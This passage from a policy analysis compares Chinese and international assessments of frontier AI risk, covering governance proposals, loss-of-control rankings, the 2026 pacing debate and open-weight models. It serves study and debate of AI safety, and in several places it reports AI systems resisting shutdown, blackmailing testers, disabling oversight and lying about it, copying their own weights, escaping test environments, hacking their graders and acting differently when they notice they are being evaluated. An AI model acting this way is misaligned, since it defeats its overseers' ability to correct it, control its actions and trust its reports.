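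DeepSeek commissioned the assessment on terms that gave it no say over the tests or findings, and Concordia AI published results that a company would be unlikely to advertise. These are good signs, but a tester that depends on consulting fees may hope for more work from the same client, and a fixed fee for one assessment doesn't remove that incentive. Regular assessments by several testers not chosen by the developer would be more convincing.

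The testers also worked only through DeepSeek's API, which lets outside programs send requests to the model, so they could see what the model wrote and did but not what happened inside it. Testers with the weights, which DeepSeek publishes for its main models, could look for internal signs that the model had detected the test and check whether it still rewrote the script when those signs were absent.

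## University and academy views: law, development and a role for the United Nations

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI want developers to test their models and stop if one is too dangerous. Scholars at Chinese universities and state academies write more about who else should be involved in decisions. Some want poorer countries to help write the rules and get more access to AI. Others want the United Nations to coordinate the response to an AI emergency, or want China's cabinet, the State Council, to have the legal power to suspend dangerous projects. Few of them test models themselves, so much of their evidence is second-hand.

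### Fudan and Tsinghua on unequal access

Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, argue that unequal access to AI is itself a risk. They work at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which released the report at WAIC in July. Two of its four parts are about cooperation between rich countries and the "Global South", meaning developing countries. Yao and colleagues divide the gap between them into six:

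| Gap | Example in the Fudan report |
|---|---|
| Computing power | North America, Europe and Asia have 484 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers |
| Data | In 2023, 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet, against 27% in low-income countries |
| Algorithms | In 2024, American institutions released 40 notable models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three |
| Tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) | A sentence in Thai, Swahili or Amharic can cost several times as much to process as the same sentence in English |
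| Applications | Singapore is far ahead of the rest of Southeast Asia in government readiness for AI |
| Ecosystem | About 2.2 billion people are offline, and about a third of Africa's computer science graduates emigrate |

They give several reasons why these gaps endanger security as well as growth. A country without its own specialists and tools struggles to detect deepfakes, data theft or AI-assisted cyberattacks, so it suffers more of the harm. A country that rents all its AI from abroad may find it too expensive to switch suppliers, which limits its freedom to set its own policies. And if only a few states have advanced military AI, others may join an arms race to catch up.

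The first reason is the most convincing on safety, but it is a stronger argument for improving countries' defences than for giving them more AI. Yao and colleagues themselves warn that terrorists and other armed groups can obtain AI more easily as it spreads. They do include safety testing tools in the help they want for poorer countries.

The Fudan report is less critical of dependence on China. It names Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a full "sovereign" AI system, although by the report's account that system uses Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. It also cites a UN agency that lists China among the places with the most computing power. China is therefore on the rich side of several of these gaps, but the report presents it mainly as a supplier of "international public goods" to the poor side.

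Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance also works on access. In November 2025 it published *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure* and an annual overview, *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance*. But neither university has a single position. Xue Lan, who leads the Tsinghua institute, signed a 2024 statement by AI experts that called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. The Fudan centre's second report at the same WAIC forum, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026) by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, covers risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence.

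### Do rules made by a few countries have standing?

Yao and colleagues think existing AI rules face a crisis of legitimacy, in which "the few make the rules and the many bear the consequences". Their examples are the European Union's AI Act, an American executive order, the G7's Hiroshima process and a partnership led by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to a report for the World Internet Conference, an annual forum organised by the CAC, seven of the 193 UN member states took part in all seven main recent governance initiatives, and 118 took part in none.

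The complaint rests on the moral claim that people who bear the consequences of a rule should help write it, and the practical claim that rules written without most countries will fit those countries badly and leave gaps. Companies could then train models where the law is weakest, which Yao and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage.

Neither claim shows that a particular rule is wrong. A good test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents works as well in Kenya as in California, whoever designed it. Wide participation matters more for whether governments adopt the test and trust its results. China also has an interest in moving rule-making to the UN, where it has more influence because it belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

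The Fudan report also contains good evidence against relying on the UN. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014 without agreeing on a binding treaty, and Yao and colleagues blame much of this on the consensus rule, which lets a few states block everyone else. They still want UN members to negotiate binding rules on the same weapons.

They partly deal with this problem by lowering their expectations. They write that the UN is short of resources, slow to act and better suited to coordinating than enforcing. They propose that regional groups supplement its work and that governments start with a short list of things nobody should do, especially in areas such as disinformation, cyberattacks and misuse of models. Yao and colleagues would reserve firm red lines for the gravest dangers, such as failures of highly autonomous systems and AI attacks on power grids.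 This is more realistic than a single global AI law, but it still depends on the major powers agreeing on what is unacceptable.

### The World Internet Conference report on catastrophic risk

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, also want the UN at the centre, but they put safety first. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and the conference released the report in Wuzhen on 8 November 2025. AI Safety in China counted around 40 expert contributors. Including the writing group, the report lists more than 70 people, some of them staff of CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba and Tencent. Some of those listed only commented on the text, so being listed doesn't show that they or their employers agree with all of it.

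The project's emphasis changed quickly. Its previous report, from April 2025, was mainly about sustainable development and the AI divide. In June, more than 20 experts discussed a draft framework for the new report. By November, Zeng and colleagues were warning of threats to human survival. In March 2026, more than 50 experts met to discuss a further report, on frontier AI specifically (World Internet Conference, 2026).

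Zeng and colleagues start from a mismatch in speed. International negotiations take years, while AI models change monthly or even weekly. Only a few countries take part in joint tests of frontier models, and no international body can quickly halt a dangerous project. They propose to close these gaps roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree to prevent loss of control and set requirements for using AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields.
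2. Countries share test platforms and risk indicators, regularly publish joint assessments of frontier models, and report safety incidents to each other.
3. A UN scientific panel helps to identify and grade new risks. Experts handle routine ones, while the gravest go to national representatives or heads of government.
4. If a catastrophe threatens, countries act together to suspend hazardous research, restrict funding or the spread of the technology, and halt dangerous deployments.

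The fourth step goes far beyond what most Chinese documents ask for and is also the hardest to carry out. Zeng and colleagues don't set the level of danger that would trigger an emergency response or name an official who could order a company to stop. They would create duties gradually through international conventions and make a country's reputation depend on its record. A government that thought it was about to win an AI race might accept the damage to its reputation.

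Zeng and colleagues borrow from other fields, including nuclear inspections, aviation standards and the World Health Organization's emergency committees, but accept that AI governance can't simply copy these institutions. Early warning would be difficult for AI. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and enriched uranium, but someone can copy a trained model onto ordinary computers.

Their evidence for catastrophic risk is less developed than their institutional plan. They ran no model tests for the report. Their main graph shows recorded AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but more than 60% of these involved digital security, human rights, privacy or transparency. A rise in such cases shows that AI causes more trouble as more people use it, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

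Zeng Yi himself has gone further than the World Internet Conference report, which recommends a halt only in an emergency. That is easier for governments and companies to support. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. He told Shen (2023), a reporter for a Shanghai newspaper, that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that six months would not be long enough to prepare. He also said that each step forward in AI requires a step forward in ethics and safety, an idea close to the 45-degree law that Zhou Bowen presented a year later. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he again argued for putting safety first.

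### Zhou Hui's "safety valve"

Zhou Hui would give China's own government the power to halt AI. He is a deputy director of the cyber and information law office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Law. In an essay summarised by AI Safety in China, he says China's current rules are fragmented and poorly coordinated, with unclear authority. He wants one law to cover AI from design to retirement, and rejects the idea that China can develop the technology first and regulate it later.

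Once that law exists, Zhou Hui would add a legal "safety valve" allowing the State Council to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He cites leading scientists who fear that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. His argument relies on expert opinion and legal design, and no test supports it.

The power would be hard to use well without a clear trigger. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui wants strict criteria so that the government cannot abuse it, but gives no threshold of capability or harm. The State Council might act too late if it had to prove that a disaster was imminent, but if a vague suspicion were enough, officials could halt a project for political reasons or to help a competitor.

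*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests thresholds that could help with this. Of its six authors, two are at Tsinghua, one is at Fudan, one is at Tongji University in Shanghai, and two are abroad. The paper proposes that regulators require every frontier developer to test for catastrophic risks and keep a "frontier safety policy". In this policy, a company commits in advance to testing for specific dangerous abilities and to adding specific safeguards if the results cross a set threshold.

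Zhang and colleagues compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which help people once a fire has started. They define an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the worst category in China's natural disaster plan. The policies would belong to the first two phases in China's emergency law, prevention and monitoring, which come before response and recovery.

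This plan has the advantage of using a system that officials already know. TC260's guidelines on emergencies in generative AI services follow the same four phases and grade incidents into four levels of severity. But a company that writes its own thresholds may set them too high, so regulators would need enough expertise to reject a lenient policy. China's emergency plan also lists AI alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. They may be right, but including AI in a list of things to monitor doesn't show how bad officials expect an AI accident to be. Zhang and colleagues note that current Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

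Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, makes a similar argument. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), he considers how to design AI safety rules with an accident like Chernobyl in mind. He wants safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems that can tolerate errors. He also wants AI systems to be transparent enough for investigators to work out who was responsible after an accident. His case rests on an analogy, but it shows that planning for an AI disaster is an acceptable subject even at a party institution.

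Legal scholars disagree on what an AI law should do. Zhou Hui led the group behind DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), one of two competing drafts by academics. The other, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, covers who is liable when someone misuses AI. It would also let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, which would help AI companies.

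Support for a comprehensive AI law may have weakened. When Zhou Hui and seven other scholars discussed the question in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), the journal's editors called faster legislation the mainstream academic view, though they noted disputes over its aims and rules. By late 2025, Zhou Hui acknowledged that China's legal scholars had no consensus on whether the country needed a comprehensive law. The editors may also have overestimated support in 2024, since they had just devoted a special feature to AI legislation.

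### Xiao Xi on AI and biological weapons

Xiao Xi, dean of the School of International and Public Affairs at Jilin University, connects catastrophic risk with unequal access. According to AI Safety in China's summary of her essay, she warns that people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further), which could make it easier for terrorists to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

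Xiao Xi thinks international law is poorly prepared for AI-related biological risk. No binding treaty deals specifically with it, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to verify that countries comply. Rivalry between the great powers makes cooperation harder, and developing countries struggle to access biological databases that matter for safety. She wants more cooperation through the UN. She also thinks AI could help governments detect outbreaks early and make better decisions in a crisis.

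The database sharing she argues for can help a poor country recognise an outbreak, but detailed data on dangerous viruses can also help someone train a model to design a worse virus. Governments would have to decide which data to share freely and which to restrict to trusted laboratories. Verification may be an easier place to start, since in 2025 President Trump and a senior State Department official also spoke in favour of using AI to check compliance with the convention.

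The newsletter presents Xiao Xi's argument as one about institutions and possible misuse, and mentions no experiments. Yao and colleagues cite one experiment on a related danger. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system built to discover drugs, and within hours it proposed about 40,000 possible chemical weapons. The experiment shows how fast AI can generate designs, but a terrorist would still have to make one of the chemicals and find a way to spread it.

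### Scepticism about extinction warnings

Many people in China see warnings of extinction from AI as remote and Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The article suggests that Beijing could simply switch off a rogue AI, shut down the internet and detain the people responsible. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate worry is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

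Shutting down a model would work against an obvious failure on computers the government controls. It would work less well if the model behaved normally until it had copied itself abroad, or if the authorities did not realise anything was wrong. Yao and colleagues write that deception by an AI is very hard to detect and could lead to severe accidents in finance, defence or critical infrastructure.

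Yet they are sceptical about acting too early. They see a dilemma because nobody can agree when artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. Governments that wait may miss their chance to control it, while those that act out of "excessive concern about AGI risks" may hold back innovation needlessly. They also open their survey of governance with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who sees AI as the next step in the evolution of the universe and wants people to embrace it. Their doubts concern timing and tone, and they don't dismiss the danger.

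*U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), an article in the newsletter China Tech Bite, claims more bluntly that the warnings serve someone's interests. It came out three weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. "All parties are scrambling to manufacture risk narratives", the article argues, to decide what counts as safe and to dominate the industry's rules. It accuses companies on both sides of the American debate, including the hardware firms that reject the warnings. But it is newsletter commentary, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese academics think.

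In the academic reports, accusations of self-interest mostly concern export controls. Zeng and colleagues write that some countries pursue strategic advantage "under the guise of 'technology control'", and Yao and colleagues describe American chip restrictions as an attempt to contain China. Both groups nevertheless share American scientists' fears about loss of control.

A company's motives also don't determine whether its warning is true. Anthropic might gain from strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, but others can test whether a model resists being shut down.

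### Where these views conflict

The academics rely on such tests more than they contribute to them. As evidence on loss of control, Yao and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test, which CAICT also cites, and a test in which OpenAI's o3 tried to disable a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. CAICT gives a figure of 7 in 100 for o3, but the results are compatible because the testers in its example had explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. Yao and colleagues also treat conversations in which two Claude models claimed to be conscious as a possible early sign of consciousness. This is much weaker evidence, because a model can learn to write such claims from human texts.

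Yao and colleagues see the concentration of computing power in a few countries as an injustice, and want to give more countries affordable access. Zeng and colleagues agree on access, but also want international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms, to stop misuse at its source. Better tests would not settle this disagreement. Shared data centres could both widen access and help prevent misuse if their operators checked who was using them and what for. Sending chips abroad would also widen access, but it would give international bodies much less control.

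The scholars also disagree about when and how broadly to legislate. Zhou Hui wants comprehensive legislation early because AI's risks could affect the whole system. Yao and colleagues at Fudan prefer strict rules only for the most serious dangers and flexible rules elsewhere, and they note that both China and the United States tend to avoid laws that might hinder innovation. China's slow progress towards an AI law is closer to the Fudan position.

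The proposals for halting AI may also conflict. Zhou Hui's proposal would let the State Council stop a Chinese laboratory under Chinese law, but the council has no authority over a laboratory in California. The coordinated emergency measures that Zeng and colleagues propose could in principle cover both, if each government gave other countries a say over its companies. That would be difficult for China, whose scholars put much weight on sovereign equality, and probably no easier for the United States.

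## How high loss of control ranks in Chinese and Western assessments

Only CAICT formally ranks loss of control. In November 2025 it rated the risk medium-low priority, below data leaks. TC260, Shanghai AI Lab and the two main international assessments don't rank risks, so there is no common scale for comparing levels of concern.

When they wrote, the international experts thought, like CAICT, that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control. The experts and CAICT differ mainly in what they conclude from a low or unknown probability. The more urgent warnings of 2026 came from the heads of American AI companies, and Beijing publicly rejected one of these in September.

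### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) limits the term "loss of control" to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It examines only active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control. People could also lose control passively, by handing more and more decisions to AI, but the report covers just part of that problem, in a chapter on human autonomy.

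Three conditions have to come together for an active loss of control:

- **Capability.** The system can plan and act alone for long periods, hide what it is doing, and stop people from regaining control.
- **Propensity.** It tends to use these abilities against people's wishes, because someone told it to or because it learned the wrong goal in training.
- **Opportunity.** People deploy it where it can do serious harm, for example with permission to run code on cloud servers.

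A simple experiment shows how a system can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and its behaviour in training looked perfect. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

The evidence on dangerous capabilities came mostly from laboratories. Some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then lied about it. Another model copied what it believed to be its own weights to a new server. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and agents lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the incidents of summer 2026.

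Experts disagree widely about the danger. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues give no probability of their own. They say the risk could be extremely severe and could require a lot of preparation before anyone knows how likely it is. CAICT also asks for monitoring and technical preparation, so its practical advice is closer to theirs than the medium-low grade suggests.

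The report makes no policy recommendations. Its chair, Bengio, did call for licensing of frontier AI in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines loss of control more broadly. It includes cases where people passively cede control, such as when economic and political influence gradually shifts to AI. It also covers the possibility that people will deliberately release highly autonomous agents.

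The contributors to this document came from 13 countries and included staff of CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, so it isn't purely Western. They took part as individuals, and the fact that two of them came from CAICT doesn't mean that CAICT has changed its ranking.

The Consensus draws on newer experiments that test parts of the problem separately, such as whether a model can copy itself, resist shutdown or improve the software that runs it. It treats the results as early evidence about particular abilities and says they do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It also acknowledges that assessing this risk still relies much more on prediction than on empirical science.

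Even so, parts of the document sound more worried than the International AI Safety Report. Some existing agents can earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. Bengio and colleagues report "credible fears" among scientists that such systems could soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace.

The Consensus is of little use for studying disagreement among experts, because the organisers wanted to record points of broad agreement. A participant who thought loss of control implausible might have accepted more research on it without the objection being recorded.

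### Where the main risks appear

The table compares the two international documents with CAICT's November 2025 ranking, version 3.0 of TC260's framework, and the risk framework and tests by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI.

| | CAICT | TC260 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal ranking of risks | Four tiers | None; a method for grading each use | None; thresholds for each risk | None | None |
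| Loss of control | Medium-low priority | Fifth principle, and all three risk classes | One of four risk categories | Malfunctions | Last of seven policy areas |
| Cyber misuse | Tests of coding models | Application risks | Misuse | Malicious use | First policy area |
| CBRN misuse | Not discussed | General commitment on catastrophic risks | Misuse (biological and chemical) | Malicious use (biological and chemical) | Second policy area (biological and chemical) |
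| Political content | Tests of compliance with law, policy and values | Illegal output, under inherent risks | No test domain | Only as influence and manipulation | No policy area |
| Data | Leaks, at medium priority | Poisoned data, under inherent risks | No test domain | Privacy outside the scope | No policy area |
| National security | No tier reported | First principle; export controls under inherent risks | No test domain | No separate category | No policy area |

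The lower rows show a clearer divide than the row on loss of control. CAICT and TC260 cover political content and data because they advise on the whole field of AI regulation. The first International AI Safety Report also covered privacy, bias and copyright, but the international experts chose to limit the second to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The omission of privacy therefore does not mean that they consider it unimportant.

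The order of a list may not reflect how important its items are. The Singapore group puts loss of control last among its policy areas, yet its executive summary lists AI that undermines control as one of three critical research priorities.

Page counts are not a much better measure. The contents list of the International AI Safety Report gives loss of control about eight pages, more than any of the other seven risks, but four of the others get seven each. In the Chinese text of TC260's framework, the class of risks that includes AI escaping human control takes up about two pages, while application risks take up six. The appendix on agents adds nine pages, and much of that material is relevant to control. A risk may also need more pages because people understand it less.

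Testing effort is probably a better guide to priorities, since tests take money and staff time. Four of Shanghai AI Lab's seven test domains concern control: deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. None of the examples from CAICT's 2026 tests directly measures loss of control. By this standard, Chinese institutions disagree with each other at least as much as China disagrees with the international experts.

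### How likely is loss of control in the near term?

The best argument for a higher estimate comes from two incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. His company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, but he admits that it has had similar, less severe incidents.

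Chinese models, like American ones, can get around the restrictions of a test environment, as Kimi K3 did in August. The Straits Times attributes the environment to the British AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke credits the finding to the American firm Frontier Security. Both may be right if the firm used the institute's software.

Neither incident was a loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. But the July incident weakens the claim that such behaviour occurs only in the laboratory, because the agents reached a real company's systems. It also gives CAICT a reason to reconsider its grade, which predates both incidents by months.

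The next step in the argument is less well supported. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast assumes that capabilities will keep growing very fast while alignment and defences do not keep up. A swarm that can break into one company might fail to keep control of millions of computers while their owners try to remove it.

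Some people in Chinese industry think the danger is further away for them. Thorbecke reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that American companies were debating. Xu said Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks", though he also acknowledged the need for balance. Chinese developers may have more time if their models are behind, but an escaped American agent could attack Chinese computers however advanced Chinese AI is, and a developer that waits to feel a risk has less time to prepare for it. Thorbecke also cites a recent paper in which DeepSeek's founder and his co-authors warn that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

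Chinese regulators have described the danger in stronger terms. According to The Straits Times, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in version 2.0 of its framework, in 2025. That version describes a sudden leap in intelligence, after which an AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The regulators and the international experts therefore largely agree on how bad the outcome could be.

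### Should a low probability mean a low priority?

People who agree on a risk's probability and severity can still rank it differently. The numbers below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Harm if it happens | Chance × harm | Rank by chance × harm | Rank by chance first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot data leak | 90% | 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Large AI-assisted cyberattack | 30% | 100 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
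| Loss of control | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |

The two methods give exactly opposite rankings. CAICT publishes no formula, but it places data leaks above loss of control, as a ranking by likelihood would.

The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose an incident like the one in July raises the chance of loss of control from 1% to 5%. Loss of control's score in the multiplication rises from 1,000 to 5,000, but it stays last when risks are sorted by likelihood. To move up one place, its likelihood would have to pass that of the cyberattack and exceed 30%, which is far too late for a harm that people may be unable to reverse.

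Multiplication also has a weakness, because nobody can measure the harm from losing control of AI. If its severity were set at 1,000 instead of 100,000, loss of control would score 10, below the cyberattack and barely above the data leak. Someone who wants a particular risk to rank first can usually choose a severity high enough to put it there.

CAICT could also defend its order by comparing how much harm spending on each risk would prevent. A programme that halved the chance of data leaks would prevent 4.5 units of expected harm a year. If the best available research lowered the chance of loss of control only from 1% to 0.999%, it would prevent one unit. It would then make sense to fund work on data leaks first, even though loss of control has a much higher score. But this argument depends on how effective the research is, which is separate from how likely the risk is and is not one of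 CAICT's three criteria.

Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" instead of choosing a formula. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. This dilemma is a stronger argument for cheap preparation now, such as better tests, than for expensive restrictions.

### Can a powerful state prevent it?

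Chinese policymakers probably see AI as governable partly because the state has power over companies, although this reason is seldom explicit in Chinese assessments. Beijing can order a company to delay or withdraw a product. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

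The state has more influence over opportunity than over the other two conditions for loss of control. A regulator can keep AI agents away from the power grid or limit what they may do there. The state has much less influence over a model's propensities, because an official who orders a company to build an obedient model can't check the result any better than the company can. The OpenAI agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI itself had set up. More government power over the company would have helped only if someone had used it to demand better containment, or had noticed the escape sooner.

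Governments also have limited power beyond their borders, and they may have their own reasons to take risks. Bengio and colleagues mention strategic pressure as one reason people might deploy AI in sensitive settings without enough safeguards. That pressure can affect government ministries as well as companies.

Amodei also thinks people can keep the danger small, but he puts more trust in careful developers and outside checks. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". He wants laws that require testing, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. China has not proposed embedded evaluators, but its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Both approaches fail if the people who can stop a model don't know that they need to.

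### Beijing's rejection of the pacing proposal

In his first essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that everyone complied. He wrote that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, not halting training.

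The proposal came with conditions that China was unlikely to accept. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Amodei warned a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" and wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. So China would have been cooperating with a plan meant partly to keep it behind. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also limited China's access to computing power.

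Two days later, when asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The word "fearmongering" suggests that he thought the warnings exaggerated, but he did not deny in his quoted reply that people could lose control of AI. On the same day, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which includes its principle on preventing loss of control. The framework makes it hard to argue that Beijing dismisses the risk, though it was not a reply to Amodei, since the committee must have written most of it before his essay appeared.

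State media attacked the plan more fiercely. The *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an expert called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless", but was criticizing his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

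Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) grants that "legitimate safety concerns" need global discussion, but accuses American executives of trying to protect their market dominance. A commentary quoted in Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* treated loss of control as a real risk, arguing that excluding China from global AI innovation would markedly increase it.

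President Trump had played down calls to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and in November Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Amodei takes the risk seriously, as do many others who reject a pause, so rejecting one does not prove a lack of concern.

Beijing's refusal provides some evidence, though weak, of how likely it thinks loss of control is. A government that expected to lose control of AI within a year would have a strong reason to consider even an unfair slowdown, but China had good reasons to reject these terms whatever it thought of the danger. An offer of equal limits on both countries, without the export controls, would be a better test.

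The summit between Trump and Xi later that month produced a smaller agreement, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, but Thorbecke is less hopeful because such a channel helps only after something has gone wrong. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon on an existing crisis line.

### What evidence would change these views

CAICT would have a strong reason to raise its grade if an agent kept itself running for weeks on computers it had no permission to use, or passed the identity checks that stopped earlier models. Given Xu's doubts about whether Chinese AI is advanced enough, an incident with a Chinese model in ordinary use would probably have more influence in China than another incident with an American model.

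People who give the risk a high priority should become less worried if more capable models misbehave less, both in everyday use and in tests the models don't recognise as tests. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether today's bad behaviour will grow into something more dangerous. Good scores on ordinary tests won't settle this, because models may recognise that they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus cites Claude 4.6, which remarked on being evaluated so often that the testing group Apollo Research decided the model's results were not reliable evidence of alignment.

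No experiment can determine how much weight to give a small chance of catastrophe, but CAICT could make its choice easier to judge by publishing its weights and the probability of losing control it would accept. Its 2024 scheme told companies to compare each risk with what society can accept, which requires the same kind of threshold.

The belief that the state could step in is easier to test. Without warning cloud companies' staff, a regulator could release a harmless agent that copies itself between several of the companies, then order them to find and delete every copy. If they succeeded within hours, that would justify more confidence in state control. If copies survived, especially on servers abroad, Chinese officials would have a reason to worry more about loss of control, even if they thought AI was no more capable than before.

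## Whether open-weight models make AI safer and more widely shared

Regulators have no hope of finding and deleting every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. China's leading developers nevertheless publish the weights of many of their best models, and Xi Jinping has encouraged them to do so. Concordia AI's September 2026 analysis, *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*, examines how China weighs the risks and benefits. Some of the Chinese scholars who defend open release also want limits on it.

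### The case for open release

Chinese officials present open models as a way to share AI with poorer countries. The Fudan scholars treat those countries' lack of access as a risk in itself. At WAIC in July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, except that China now mainly offers models instead of loans. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, calls powerful open-weight models a "digital public good". Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

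Openness also lets outsiders inspect a model. Anyone who has the weights can examine the model's internal activity, run as many test attacks as they like, and add their own protections. TC260 makes the point about inspection indirectly in version 3.0 of its framework, where it criticises closed models as hard to audit. Zhang and his co-author Xu Lei similarly object that foreign closed models leave Chinese users dependent on systems that nobody in China can oversee.

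Chinese writers usually discuss monopoly as a problem of American dominance. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in 2025 that an open-source community helps China secure its technological autonomy and draw on developers around the world. Zhang and Xu add that Washington has little power to stop published weights from spreading. The spread of these weights would break an American monopoly on models, but it would do much less to reduce the concentration of computing power that the Fudan scholars consider unjust.

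The fourth argument is about supply. In May 2026, the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Zhang and Xu explain that a ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot oversee the model, and may lose the service at any time. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems, but its supplier can still cut the ministry off. If the ministry has the weights, it can run the model offline and train it further on classified data.

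### The case for limits

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without its guardrails or weaken its refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was much safer with guardrails than without, which suggests that a downloader can remove much of the protection by leaving them out.

Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 of TC260's framework as a sign of growing official worry about the abuse of open-source models. In version 3.0, the committee warned specifically about the removal of safeguards.

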